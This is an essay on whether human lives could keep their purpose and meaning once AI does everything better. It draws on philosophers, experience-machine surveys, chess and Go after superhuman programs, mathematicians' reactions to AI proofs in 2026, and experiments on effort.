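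The most serious reply is that the competitors might not be human. In Schwitzgebel's example, one has to wrestle another superintelligence for an inch of ground, which Ana couldn't do. Bostrom describes uploads that outsource their arithmetic to specialists, then their use of language, and finally the decisions about their personal lives. Uploads that keep doing these things for themselves lose out. In the worst case, the winners aren't conscious, and nobody in an immensely productive civilization can enjoy anything. In another of his scenarios, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive drudgery. In a passage of *Superintelligence* headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warns against assuming that such workers would suffer just because we would. They might love the work, in which case scarcity would supply plenty of purpose, but to beings that didn't want leisure.

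If Ana stayed unenhanced, she might gain nothing from this competition and go hungry. If the law protected her property, she could stay comfortable while people's share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero, but nobody would need her in either case. To take part, she would have to enhance herself at the pace her rivals set. The slow growth that Yudkowsky hopes for is possible only if somebody has already restrained the competition.

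### Whether struggle is welcome

Anyone who looks forward to a future like this has to believe that struggle under real scarcity is at least acceptable. Such struggle can give people a natural purpose. A colonist who builds a good seed is responding to a shortage that nobody invented to keep her busy, and her failure would have consequences outside any game. Most people in history lived with scarcity, and few seem to have thought their lives pointless. People who have built a farm or business from nothing sometimes call the hard years their best.

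However, those are the people whose farms survived. At Hanson's frontier, thousands of seeds may fail for every one that settles an oasis, and some of the failed seeds may be carrying minds. People who lived with scarcity also usually took food and medicine when they could get them.

If the scarcity is unavoidable, the purpose it gives people is a real consolation. But if people could prevent it by limiting how fast they multiply, that purpose would not justify letting it happen, just as giving people purpose would not justify withholding a cure. Neither Schwitzgebel nor Hanson recommends letting avoidable scarcity happen. Schwitzgebel offers a prediction, and Hanson writes that he is neither praising nor criticizing his frontier, because he can imagine better and worse worlds.

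## Whether a purpose must make a difference

A colonist on Hanson's frontier has a hard life, but her work matters, because if she builds a bad seed, it dies. In a solved world, hardly anything important would depend on what people did, individually or together. They could be busy and happy, but whether their lives could also be meaningful is the deepest disagreement about such a world, because it would remain even if everyone agreed about the technology, the government and the pleasures available.

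### A cure one minute early

An act's counterfactual difference is the value of the outcome with the act minus the value of the outcome without it. Suppose a doctor cures a man of an infection that would have killed him if untreated, and he lives another thirty years. Her act gives him thirty years of life if nobody else could have treated him, but it only spares him a minute of fever if a machine would have cured him a minute later.

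How much difference she makes depends on how good the machine is. If her treatment is certain to work and the machine's works 90% of the time, she adds three years to his life on average. If the machine's works 99.99% of the time, she adds about a day. If hers works only 98% of the time and he can have just one of the two, choosing hers over the 99.99% treatment shortens his life by about seven months on average.

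The doctor still cured her patient, and the machine never treated him. A person can cause a result without making a difference to whether it happens. A man who shoots a traveller dead is a murderer even if a second gunman would have shot the traveller a minute later. It would be odd to blame people for harm that would have happened anyway but deny them credit for good that would have happened anyway, so the doctor can fairly say that she saved a life.

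Suppose a doctor cures a patient a minute before a machine would have. If she had never heard of the machine, she was trying to save him. But if she knew it was about to start, she had lost most of her reason to act. She could only have been trying to spare him a minute of fever or to be the one who cured him, and competing for credit isn't very admirable. In a solved world, everyone would know about the machines, so people could still cause good things, but seldom for the reason that makes causing them admirable. The exceptions are natural purposes, such as visiting a friend who wants to see you.

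### Producing good and loving it

In *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, Thaddeus Metz (2011), a leading philosopher of meaning in life, asks what some plainly meaningful lives have in common. His examples are Mother Teresa, Mandela, Darwin, Einstein, Dostoyevsky and Picasso, or at least the stereotypes of them. His initial answer is that people gain great meaning by directing their reason, positively and substantially, towards "fundamental conditions of human existence", which are roughly the things on which a great deal else depends. Darwin worked out natural selection, which explains much about living things. Mandela fought for people's freedom to run their own lives, and most of what they do with their lives depends on that freedom.

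Hammerton reports Bostrom's view that, on Metz's theory, life in a solved world would lack a crucial ingredient. A person has to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value, and people whose efforts are all redundant can't do that.

This may concede too much, since the doctor still produced a cure even though her effort was redundant. Metz's demand may also be milder than it sounds. *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, a review, says Metz wants any theory to explain, among other things, why meaning is "particularly enhanced" when a person brings about something of final value. Producing value would then add a lot of meaning without being required for it. Somebody in a solved world who spent years coming to understand natural selection would be directing her reason at a fundamental condition, and ought to get some meaning from it. But all six people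 on Metz's list changed or made something, and none is famous just for understanding someone else's discovery.

In Hammerton's account, Bostrom replies that people can orient themselves towards the good just by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good around them. A solved world would give them better opportunities to do this than they have now. Bostrom asks why that isn't enough.

Today, merely appreciating what is good is clearly not enough. A rich man who weeps at reports of a famine but gives nothing has the right feelings, but they count for little because he could help. In a solved world there would be no famine, so a woman who loved other people's happiness would be leaving nothing undone. The usual reason for thinking less of mere appreciation would no longer apply. Aristotle reasoned similarly about the gods. He found it absurd to picture them repaying debts or facing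 dangers, and concluded that their activity must be contemplation.

Bostrom's reply seems right but incomplete, because leaving nothing undone still falls short of doing something. It's also hard to know what virtue amounts to when there is no occasion to exercise it. A woman who has never been in danger may believe she is brave, and in a solved world she might believe it for a thousand years without ever having to test it.

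Bostrom also offers his own theory, which he calls meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose. Chace, who attributes the idea to Metz, explains that a purpose is encompassing if it takes up a lot of a person's time and energy, and transcendental if it serves something beyond her mundane life. A gambling habit can be encompassing without being transcendental, while visiting a grave once a year may be transcendental but takes too little time to be encompassing. A nun's life of prayer is both, and a life devoted to Bach's music may be too. Both lives would still be possible in a plastic utopia.

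On this theory, people don't have to produce anything good for their lives to be meaningful. Hammerton accepts that the theory is plausible but objects that Bostrom never systematically defends it against its rivals. The gap matters because someone who thinks that meaning requires making a difference can agree that the Bach lover is devoted but still deny that her life is meaningful, and would need an argument to be persuaded otherwise. *Deep Utopia* doesn't follow its arguments through to the end. In Chace's description, a dean cuts off the final lecture before it reaches a definitive answer, and the students complain that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery".

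Hammerton also complains that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh pleasure against a shortage of meaning. This matters because different ways of combining them can give opposite results. Suppose a good life today has 10 units of pleasure and 5 of meaning, and a life in a solved world has 100 units of pleasure and no meaning. Adding the two gives today's life 15 and the solved world 100, but multiplying them gives today's life 50 and the solved world 0.

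Simple multiplication can't be right, because it implies that a person whose life has no meaning gains nothing when a dentist cures her toothache. A more believable view is that a life needs a certain amount of meaning, and that above this amount, more happiness can make up for having less meaning than other people. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* takes a position of this sort on the milder case in which only wage work ends, arguing that people would lose specific sources of meaning but could still lead sufficiently meaningful lives. For a solved world, the answer would then depend on how much meaning is sufficient and whether devotion to Bach can provide it.

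### What Lederman and Grace would miss

Some people who have thought about this still feel that something would be lost. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has had fits of dread about once a week since ChatGPT came out. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), he works through what the dread might be about and rejects much of it.

Lederman's parents treated scientists as heroes, and he grew up thinking of a discovery as one of life's prizes. But discoveries can run out. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott, who arrived a month later, was devastated to find Amundsen's flag. If machines make every discovery in mathematics and science first, nobody will be able to live as Amundsen did. Lederman decides, though, that being first isn't what matters. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we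 wouldn't think any worse of Fleming's life, because he still relieved suffering on Earth.

The example is a good argument against the value of being first, but it doesn't apply to people in a solved world, because the alien kept penicillin to itself and Fleming still made an enormous difference. A closer comparison would be an alien ship due to land with penicillin a week after Fleming noticed his mould. His patients would then have recovered without him, and it's much less clear that we would think his life had gone just as well.

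Lederman treats service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, as good in itself. Service would end in a solved world, and he thinks everyone should admit that this would be a loss, but he denies that it would be a loss on balance. Much work is miserable, and he finds it narcissistic to lament the end of other people's suffering "just because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero".

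Lederman compares the grief that remains with what he saw in Sellero, his in-laws' village in the Italian Alps. Chestnuts once mattered so much in the valley that one street is called bread street, and the local dialects have separate words for chestnuts boiled, dried, and dried then boiled again. The young no longer speak the dialects. Older people are sorry about it, but none of them wants to go back fifty years, to when they couldn't be sure of a meal. People can reasonably grieve for something even when losing it was good on the whole. Those who live through the change feel this kind of grief, but Lederman expects his own grandchildren to be fine.

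One of the losses Lederman describes doesn't depend on anybody making much of a difference alone, and it seems to be the strongest part of his case. He says that his own work is "off in a little backwater of human thought", but he understands enough of what leading researchers are doing to feel part of the advancement of knowledge. He fears that a superintelligence's projects would be as alien to him as ours are to a cockroach. His grandchildren would be shut out as well, whether or not they minded. He still thinks that love, new art, chosen projects such as marathons, and the work of becoming a particular person would more than compensate.

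In her short essay *The other side of the tidal wave* (2023), Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, guesses that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades. She says she is more distressed than that risk alone would make her, because she finds it hard to picture life going well even if people survive. She expects to lose writing, explaining things, thinking, learning, making things, pride in skills, friendships in which people can be of any use to each other, and any easy way of telling what is conscious.

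Most of these activities could continue. A machine that writes better than Grace doesn't stop her from writing, and people would still have to do their own thinking if they wanted to have thoughts. But these activities would no longer be useful, and people might no longer take pride in them. Uncertainty about which beings are conscious is a separate problem and would be just as bad if everybody had a job.

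Grace's main complaint seems to be about how the change would come. She doesn't trust that the replacements would be good or that anything could be reversed. In a reply to readers, she calls it a red flag when powerful processes beyond your control replace everything in your life. She says people would be less calm about a smaller change that felt close, such as being forced to move to New York. A slow change that people could undo would answer much of this objection, whatever the right theory of meaning is. It would do less for Lederman, who grieves even though he already believes the new world could be better.

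### Whether people are redundant already

Astral Codex Ten argues that a solved world may offer nobody a way to make a unique contribution that directly affects many living people, but that most people don't make one now. They are "just sort of getting by", and they could do that in utopia while living in constant bliss.

Even some great contributions were less necessary than they look. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an essay that contained the theory of natural selection. Without Darwin, the world would have had the theory at about the same time, though with far less evidence for it. Yet Darwin is on Metz's list, and his place there is uncontroversial. A person can evidently have a very meaningful life even if someone else would soon have done much of what made her famous.

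Surgeons are replaceable too, since a colleague will operate if one of them is ill, but the colleague's time is scarce. Suppose a hospital has a waiting list and ten surgeons who each do 200 operations a year. If one surgeon leaves and the hospital can't replace her, the other nine take over her emergencies, and 200 less urgent patients go without hip replacements and cataract operations. Her work was therefore making a difference, though mostly to people she never met. (If the hospital hires a surgeon away from another town, patients there go without instead.) Under deep redundancy there would be no waiting list, so a person who operated wouldn't free a machine to help anybody else.

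People today also rarely know for certain that someone else will help. A walker who sees a child struggling in a river may suspect that the man behind her is a better swimmer, but she would be foolish to wait to see whether he goes in.

The comparison fails most badly for groups. Suppose forty people carry sandbags to save a town from a flood. Each carries thirty, for a total of 1,200, and the wall needs only 1,000. The wall would still have held if any one of them had stayed home, so each person's counterfactual difference is just thirty spare bags. All forty can still be proud, because together they saved the town. If a machine had been standing by to hold back the river, the town would have survived even if all of them had stayed home.

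People have always lived in societies that needed somebody's work. Aristocrats weren't needed, but their tenants were. Most people are dispensable individually, but they belong to families, trades and towns that somebody would badly miss. Lederman describes this belonging when he talks about his backwater, and it is much easier to have than a unique contribution. So "You weren't making much difference anyway" is a fair reply to someone who dreamed of being Darwin, but a poor one to someone who was glad to carry thirty bags.

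### The experience machine

Technology could give people the feeling of having saved the town, but that feeling might not be enough. Nozick raised a similar question in 1974, when he asked readers whether they would spend their lives in an experience machine. They wouldn't know they were in it, and nobody would have to stay out to look after others, because everyone could plug in. Nozick assumed that most readers would refuse, and for decades philosophers treated their refusal as a decisive argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it.

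Some philosophers then surveyed people about the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's question to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 84% preferred reality. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question by telling students that their whole lives so far had taken place in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, later compared equally pleasant lives, and Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, looked at the effect of losing friends and family.

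| Experiment | People asked | Choice | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | 79 students | Nozick's original | 84% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for a life nobody describes | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave it for a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave it to be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | About 80 students | Advise a stranger; the machine is far more enjoyable | 45% |
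| Rowland | 81 people online | Advise a stranger; both lives are equally happy | 90% |
| Weijers | 140 American adults | A tidied version of Nozick's question | 58% |
| Weijers | 101 American adults | The same, but family and friends are all in machines of their own | 32% |

If people valued reality for itself, it shouldn't matter much whether they start inside or outside the machine. De Brigard's students mostly weren't eager to leave it, even for Monaco, and he concluded that people are attached to whatever life they already have. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still explains the reluctance to plug in partly by this attachment to the status quo. But the groups had only 24 students each, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. De Brigard also never put Nozick's own question to his students, so the comparison with 84% compares different people in different classrooms.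 And it isn't an irrational bias to want to keep everyone you have ever known, all of whom you would lose by leaving the machine, as the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Boris must now settle in one, and most of his best experiences happened in the machine. A small majority thought he should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug in under Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 16 points of this 40-point shift to removing irrelevant details, 12 to asking about a stranger and 12 to giving Boris equal time in both. On these figures, status quo bias is real but accounts for less than a third of the change.

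Rowland noticed that the machine offered Boris a much happier life, so even people who cared about reality might have told him to take it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls it a serious mistake not to let people answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. People who saw no difference should have ticked the two boxes about equally often, and only eight people ticked the machine, so probably no more than about sixteen of the 81 were indifferent. Some people may have ticked "real" because it sounds more respectable, but most also wrote that reality matters in itself. Together, these results most likely mean that people value reality but will give up a good deal of it for enough pleasure or to escape from prison.

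People seem to value other people's company even more. Only 42% of the American adults in Weijers's study would initially enter the machine, but 68% would if their families and friends had already entered their own machines and they could never meet again outside. Much of people's apparent attachment to reality may come from their attachment to particular people in it.

This should comfort Bostrom, because people in a solved world, unlike those in an experience machine, would know where they were and have real friends. The experience pill, which Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about, is a closer match to a solved world. It would make people feel wonderful without changing how they perceive their surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that 29% chose pleasure when it came from a machine and 53% when it came from the pill.

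But a person who takes the pill today may still have patients or children who need her, and in a solved world she wouldn't. The experiments don't separate being in touch with reality from being needed in it. To separate them, researchers would have to offer Boris two real lives, equally happy and with the same friends, and tell him that in one of them the town would flood without him and his neighbours.

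## Whether effort keeps its value when machines do better

Nobody has tested that choice, but some people lived through part of it when machines overtook them at something they had spent years on. Chess players have had almost thirty years to get used to this, Go players about ten, and mathematicians a few months. All of them were still needed for other things, so we can learn only a limited amount from their experience about a solved world.

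### Chess since Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Today a free phone program can beat any human, so anyone who played chess only to find the best move has had no reason to continue for years.

Far more people seem to play chess now than before machines became better at it. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Those figures overstate the number of players, since some people have several accounts and many never come back. Machines also don't explain much of the growth, a lot of which followed the lockdowns of 2020 and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Still, the figures show that people have not abandoned chess even though machines play it better.

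Audiences have also stayed with humans. Chess programs, or engines, have their own championships, which far fewer people watch even though the engines play much better than any grandmaster. Broadcasts of human tournaments usually show an engine's evaluation of the position beside the board, so the audience knows about a blunder before the player does. People watch to see whether the player will find the best move. Prize money at the very top has not grown, though. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, compared with $3 million in 1990, when a dollar bought more than twice as much.

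The standard of play in chess has held up well. Anthony Strittmatter, Uwe Sunde and Dainis Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, compared the moves in more than 24,000 professional games, played over 125 years, with the moves a chess engine would choose. Recent generations reached a high level at younger ages, possibly because they could train on computers.

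Some people think professional chess has become worse to play. Charles Burke, a student writing in *What if Everything Goes Right?* (Burke 2026), calls it "the art of most skillfully imitating a machine". Professionals now have to study engine moves for hours before a game, and cheating usually means getting secret help from a computer. In the 2018 world championship match, all twelve games at the normal time limit were draws. Magnus Carlsen, who won the match on tie-breaks, announced in 2022 that he would not defend his title again because he lacked the motivation. He has since promoted freestyle chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order so that nobody can memorize an engine's opening. Players can evidently restore a lost difficulty by changing the rules, as Suits's account of games as unnecessary obstacles would suggest.

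In *The Queen's Gambit*, a study of chess tournaments, Eren Bilen and Alexander Matros (2023) found that people play worse when one competitor is far stronger than everyone else, although a slightly stronger one can motivate them. An engine would discourage players even more, but tournament organizers don't let engines enter, so a person still comes first.

Chess is therefore good evidence that effort, competition and challenge can survive a superior machine, but much weaker evidence about purpose. The game never had a practical use for engines to take over, and most players also had jobs, pupils or children, which the engines did not affect.

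### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

In March 2016 DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had learned Go as an art in which a player's style expressed his character, and he thought AI had destroyed much of the awe people felt at originality.

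AlphaGo was probably not Lee Sedol's only reason for retiring. He had talked in 2013 of retiring within about three years, he had been in dispute with the Korean professional association since 2016, and he kept playing for more than three years after the match. But there is no good reason to doubt that the machine spoiled the game for him. He had spent much of his career as the best player in the world, so he lost a position that hardly anybody else had held. The two-hundredth best player lost much less, because she already knew that 199 people could beat her.

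Most Go professionals kept playing, and their play changed. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They measured a move's quality by having a strong Go program estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's preferred move; a smaller gap meant a better move. These comparisons required 58 billion simulated game positions. The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move at which a game's sequence differed from every earlier game on record.

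Players' decisions began to improve markedly after superhuman AI appeared. Players also made new moves more often, and those moves became associated with better play. In a 2023 essay about the study, Henrik Karlsson reports that about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorized from an AI, and the other 60% came from moves that differed from the AI's.

This result is encouraging for anyone who feared that professionals would give up or just copy, but it doesn't refute Lee. A program judged the quality of the moves, so a player who learned to think more like a program would score higher even if her games had lost all their character. "Novel" means new to the record of human games, so a player may have got the idea from her computer. The study also measures only the moves of people who were still playing, so Lee's loss of enjoyment could not lower the average after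 he retired.

### What mathematicians say they have lost

Nobody can keep machines out of mathematics the way organizers keep them out of chess tournaments. A person can prove a theorem again after an AI has proved it, but everyone who needed the theorem already has it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that the model solved less than 10% of the problems it attempted. But by late November, AI had proved both the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks the second proof, "for now", as the year's most important result in its field.

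People who mostly wanted to know the answers have coped best with machines outdoing them. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computing. When an AI proved it in November, Aaronson (2026) reported the proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* and cheerfully reminded readers that he had been right. Later that month his dinner guests sat at the table with their phones out, waiting for the next proof. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) compares the experience to Galileo's first look at the stars through a telescope.

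His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had a harder autumn. She had spent most of her career working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI's October release contained one. Their nine-year-old son told her that she had "got *cooked*". Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that she was probably feeling every emotion at once. She could take some comfort in having always believed the conjecture, which many colleagues doubted. She found the proof almost impossible to read without an AI's help, and thought a more natural one might still exist.

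That leaves understanding as something for people to do. Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that a computer-checked proof gives him no understanding. Madore (2026) writes in *Letter to a worried student* that computers can't do people's understanding for them, and that solutions serve no purpose unless humans understand them. The first claim is true, just as nobody can enjoy a meal for somebody else. The second goes too far, because a faster algorithm saves time whether or not anyone knows why it works. A superintelligence could also explain a proof better than any colleague. Mathematicians could then understand far more than they do now, with much less effort, and nobody would be relying on their understanding.

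Aaronson says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) that he doesn't expect to be "actually needed to prove" another theorem, and this bothers him. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton describes a loss to mathematicians as a group. He says open problems are a resource that they built up over decades or centuries, and that these problems gave the community its structure and long-term goals. Lederman fears that he will no longer feel part of a shared effort.

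Others loved the struggle. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student describes spending months on a lemma, failing, going for a walk and starting again. The mathematician Terence Tao proposes a "Math 2.0" in which people do more explaining and synthesis, and in his slides, *Math 2.0* (2026), he calls problem-solving only a stand-in for more valuable goals. The student replies that they came to mathematics to discover things, not to curate what machines discover, and plans to leave after the doctorate. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), the professor Álvaro Lozano-Robledo says that many students think the same way.

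Someone who loves the struggle for itself could presumably keep struggling at home. The student's letter suggests why this doesn't appeal. The months of failure were also an apprenticeship, and they led to discoveries within a profession that cared about them. Without the discoveries and the profession, the same months may seem less worthwhile. An activity's final value can depend on what it leads to, even for someone who sincerely says she loves the activity itself.

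Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, likens AI to doping in *Slow Maths* (2026). Gallagher argues that the process and the shared effort matter more than the result, and wants mathematicians to stop racing to publish. One reader answers that running marathons is a hobby for most people, and that governments may not pay for a hobby. That is a good objection to slow mathematics as a career, but it leaves open whether it would be worth doing unpaid.

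Ego is also part of why people value effort. In *Math, Beauty, and Ego*, A.T. (2026), an undergraduate, thinks that mathematics has always been as much about ego as about beauty, and that AI is separating the two. Similarly, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records. People may find that culture harder to give up than they expect. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) recalls that as an undergraduate he knew several students who could follow the ideas but needed much longer than the fastest, and almost all of them eventually abandoned research. They were behind other people rather than machines, but he says everyone will now learn what being behind is like.

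All this testimony comes from people who chose to write, many of them within days of a shock. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) found the community's tone generally positive, but his piece appeared on October 5, the day before OpenAI's release. Lee Sedol took more than three years to stop playing, so it is far too early to say how mathematicians will adapt.

### Careers and meaning

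Early-career mathematicians have an obvious reason to be miserable about their job prospects, whether or not they doubt that their work has meaning. In a survey by doctoral students at MIT, 70% were reconsidering an academic future and 76.3% expected more trouble finding an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. The 70% probably includes people who still want an academic job but don't expect to get one, people who no longer want one, and people who aren't sure which group they belong to.

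Senior people provide better evidence of a loss of meaning. Aaronson and Gallagher have secure posts, yet each describes losing something. The anonymous student lacks that security but says the decision is not about jobs or about AI being better at mathematics. In July, before the big releases, Hampshire (2026) accepted in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* that nobody would pay him to do mathematics in the evenings, but said that his "spiritual crisis" was about something else.

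People can be wrong about their own motives. A professor whose salary is safe may still fear for her reputation, her grants and her students' prospects. Mark Hagen, a mathematician at Bristol, sensibly also asks researchers about their place in the profession and the economy in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026). But answering is voluntary, the answers are public, and Hagen says the questionnaire isn't meant to be rigorous. A better survey would ask mathematicians how they would feel if their salaries were guaranteed for life, and follow up five years later to find out which of those with secure salaries were still trying to prove things without help.

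### The hunt for high-ranking curves

Mathematicians aren't redundant yet. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points that someone needs in order to generate all the solutions that are fractions, leaving aside a finite number of exceptions. Most such curves have rank 0 or 1. The record stood at 28 from 2006 and at 29 from 2024, and in August 2026 two people using Claude reached 30 and then 31. The search had taken mathematicians years, and Claude beat the record in days, according to Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. (These are all minimum values, since the true rank of a record curve may be higher.)

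The record rank is now 32, which three known curves reach. Samuel Li, a microchip engineer who does number theory in his spare time, estimates that he and others have searched about ten billion billion curves to find them. All the new curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies devised in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Li has found several more surfaces that work. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that nobody knew whether ranks have an upper limit, and that neither humans nor computers showed any sign of the new idea that seems necessary to find out.

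People have made real contributions to this hunt. Elkies supplied the idea, Li extended it, and an amateur using AI has helped set world records. But the evidence that people have something AI lacks is weak. Both are stuck on the main question, and four days after the article appeared, AI settled VP ≠ VNP, another question that had long defeated people. The hunt shows how people and machines can share work while each still has something to add, but a superintelligence would by definition end that arrangement.

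### Experiments on effort

Psychologists have found that people dislike effort but value things more because of it. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola (2018) call this *The Effort Paradox*.

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies, covering 4,670 participants and 358 tasks. People found tasks more unpleasant the more mental effort they took, with a strong correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most people will therefore be tempted to let a machine do a task for them if it can, whatever they later think of the result.

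*The IKEA Effect* (2012), by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely, is the best-known evidence that people value things more when they make them themselves. In one experiment, 52 people either assembled a plain storage box or inspected one that somebody else had assembled. The builders bid an average of 78 cents for their box, about 63% more than the 48 cents bid by the others. The boxes were the same, so the extra value came from having built one. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to enjoy making things that a machine could make just as well.

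However, the effect depended on finishing. In another experiment, with 39 people, those who completed a box bid $1.46, while those who had to stop partway bid 59 cents. Hurka, by contrast, gives a climber a good deal of credit for an unfinished climb.

People also seem to care what happens to their work afterwards. In *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (2008), Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid 40 students to build Lego figures, offering a little less for each successive one. Students who saw their figures accumulate built 10.6 on average, while those who watched the experimenter take each figure apart as they built the next averaged 7.2 for the same pay rates. A journal has since retracted a different paper that Ariely co-wrote, because of fabricated data, so independent tests matter. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Jesse Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired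 about 2,500 people online to label medical images. People told that they were helping researchers find tumour cells were more likely to take part, and labelled more images, than people told nothing about the purpose. Those told that their work would be thrown away labelled as many images as those told nothing, but less carefully.

A person in a solved world would know that nobody needed her work, but she wouldn't have to watch someone dismantle it. Her position would be closer to that of the participants who heard nothing about the purpose of their work. They kept working for pay, with somewhat less enthusiasm. The experiment can't show whether they would have kept going for thirty years.

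Aidan Campbell, Yiyi Wang and Inzlicht argue in *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning* (2025) that exertion itself may be part of what makes an activity feel meaningful, which would help explain why people pay to run marathons. If they are right, people could get a sense of meaning from hard work that makes no difference to anybody. Those who think meaning requires making a difference would reply that this feeling is mistaken, and people's ratings of how meaningful a task feels can't settle whether it is.

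Using AI for one task may make working alone on the next less appealing. *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Some participants used AI for a task such as drafting an email and then did a different task alone, while others did both alone. AI improved people's work on the first task, but the benefit didn't carry over to the second. When people went from working with AI to working alone, their interest in the task for its own sake fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%, though they felt more in control.

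The tasks were short, paid office chores, and the second may have seemed dull only because the first was so easy. A chess player who trains with an engine before a tournament, by contrast, has chosen the game and wants to win. So the result is a poor guide to what people will do with activities they already love. It is more worrying for activities that people come to love only after a dull or frustrating start, such as learning the piano, German or most of mathematics.

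### Two kinds of adaptation

People have adapted before when machines overtook them. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi that he had calculated by hand, but he got everything after the 527th wrong. Lederman recounts that Shanks later spent years on a table of reciprocals of prime numbers that a machine of the 1940s could have produced in a day. Hart (2026) points out in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* that "computer" was once a job title. Hardly anyone mourns hand calculation now, and even Lederman doesn't, though he is sad for Shanks. But mathematicians who no longer had to calculate could turn to proving theorems, which they still did better than machines.

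Lee Sedol's later life is also hard to interpret. In 2025 he took a teaching post at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology. He may have recovered from losing to AlphaGo because people can get used to almost anything, or because he found students who needed a teacher. The same uncertainty applies to chess players who are happy even though computers play better.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people whose main pursuit machines had come to do better, and compare those whom someone still relied on with those nobody relied on. Suppose both groups rated their sense of purpose at 7 out of 10 beforehand. If both were back at 7 after five years, that would be evidence that people simply adapt. If the first group returned to 7 and the second was still at 5, that would suggest that being needed elsewhere had restored the first group's sense of purpose.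 Researchers would also need to study people nobody relied on but whose pursuit no machine had affected, to check whether loneliness alone had lowered the second group's rating.

Random assignment would be better still, because people who are already unhappy may lose both their pastimes and the people who rely on them. A new experiment could build on the trial in the Rohingya camps, where a job did more for people than the same money without one. One group would again get a useful job. Another would get the same pay to play in a well-run football or chess league, with coaches, rivals and a crowd. A third would do the useful job knowing that a machine was available to do it just as well. If the league did as much good as the job, games could probably replace more of what work provides than pessimists think. If the job helped only people who believed that nothing else would do it, that would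 be the best evidence yet for the pessimists' view.

Even then, the footballers' mothers and younger brothers would need them at home. No ethical experiment could remove that need, and the players might enjoy the leagues partly because they were still needed elsewhere.
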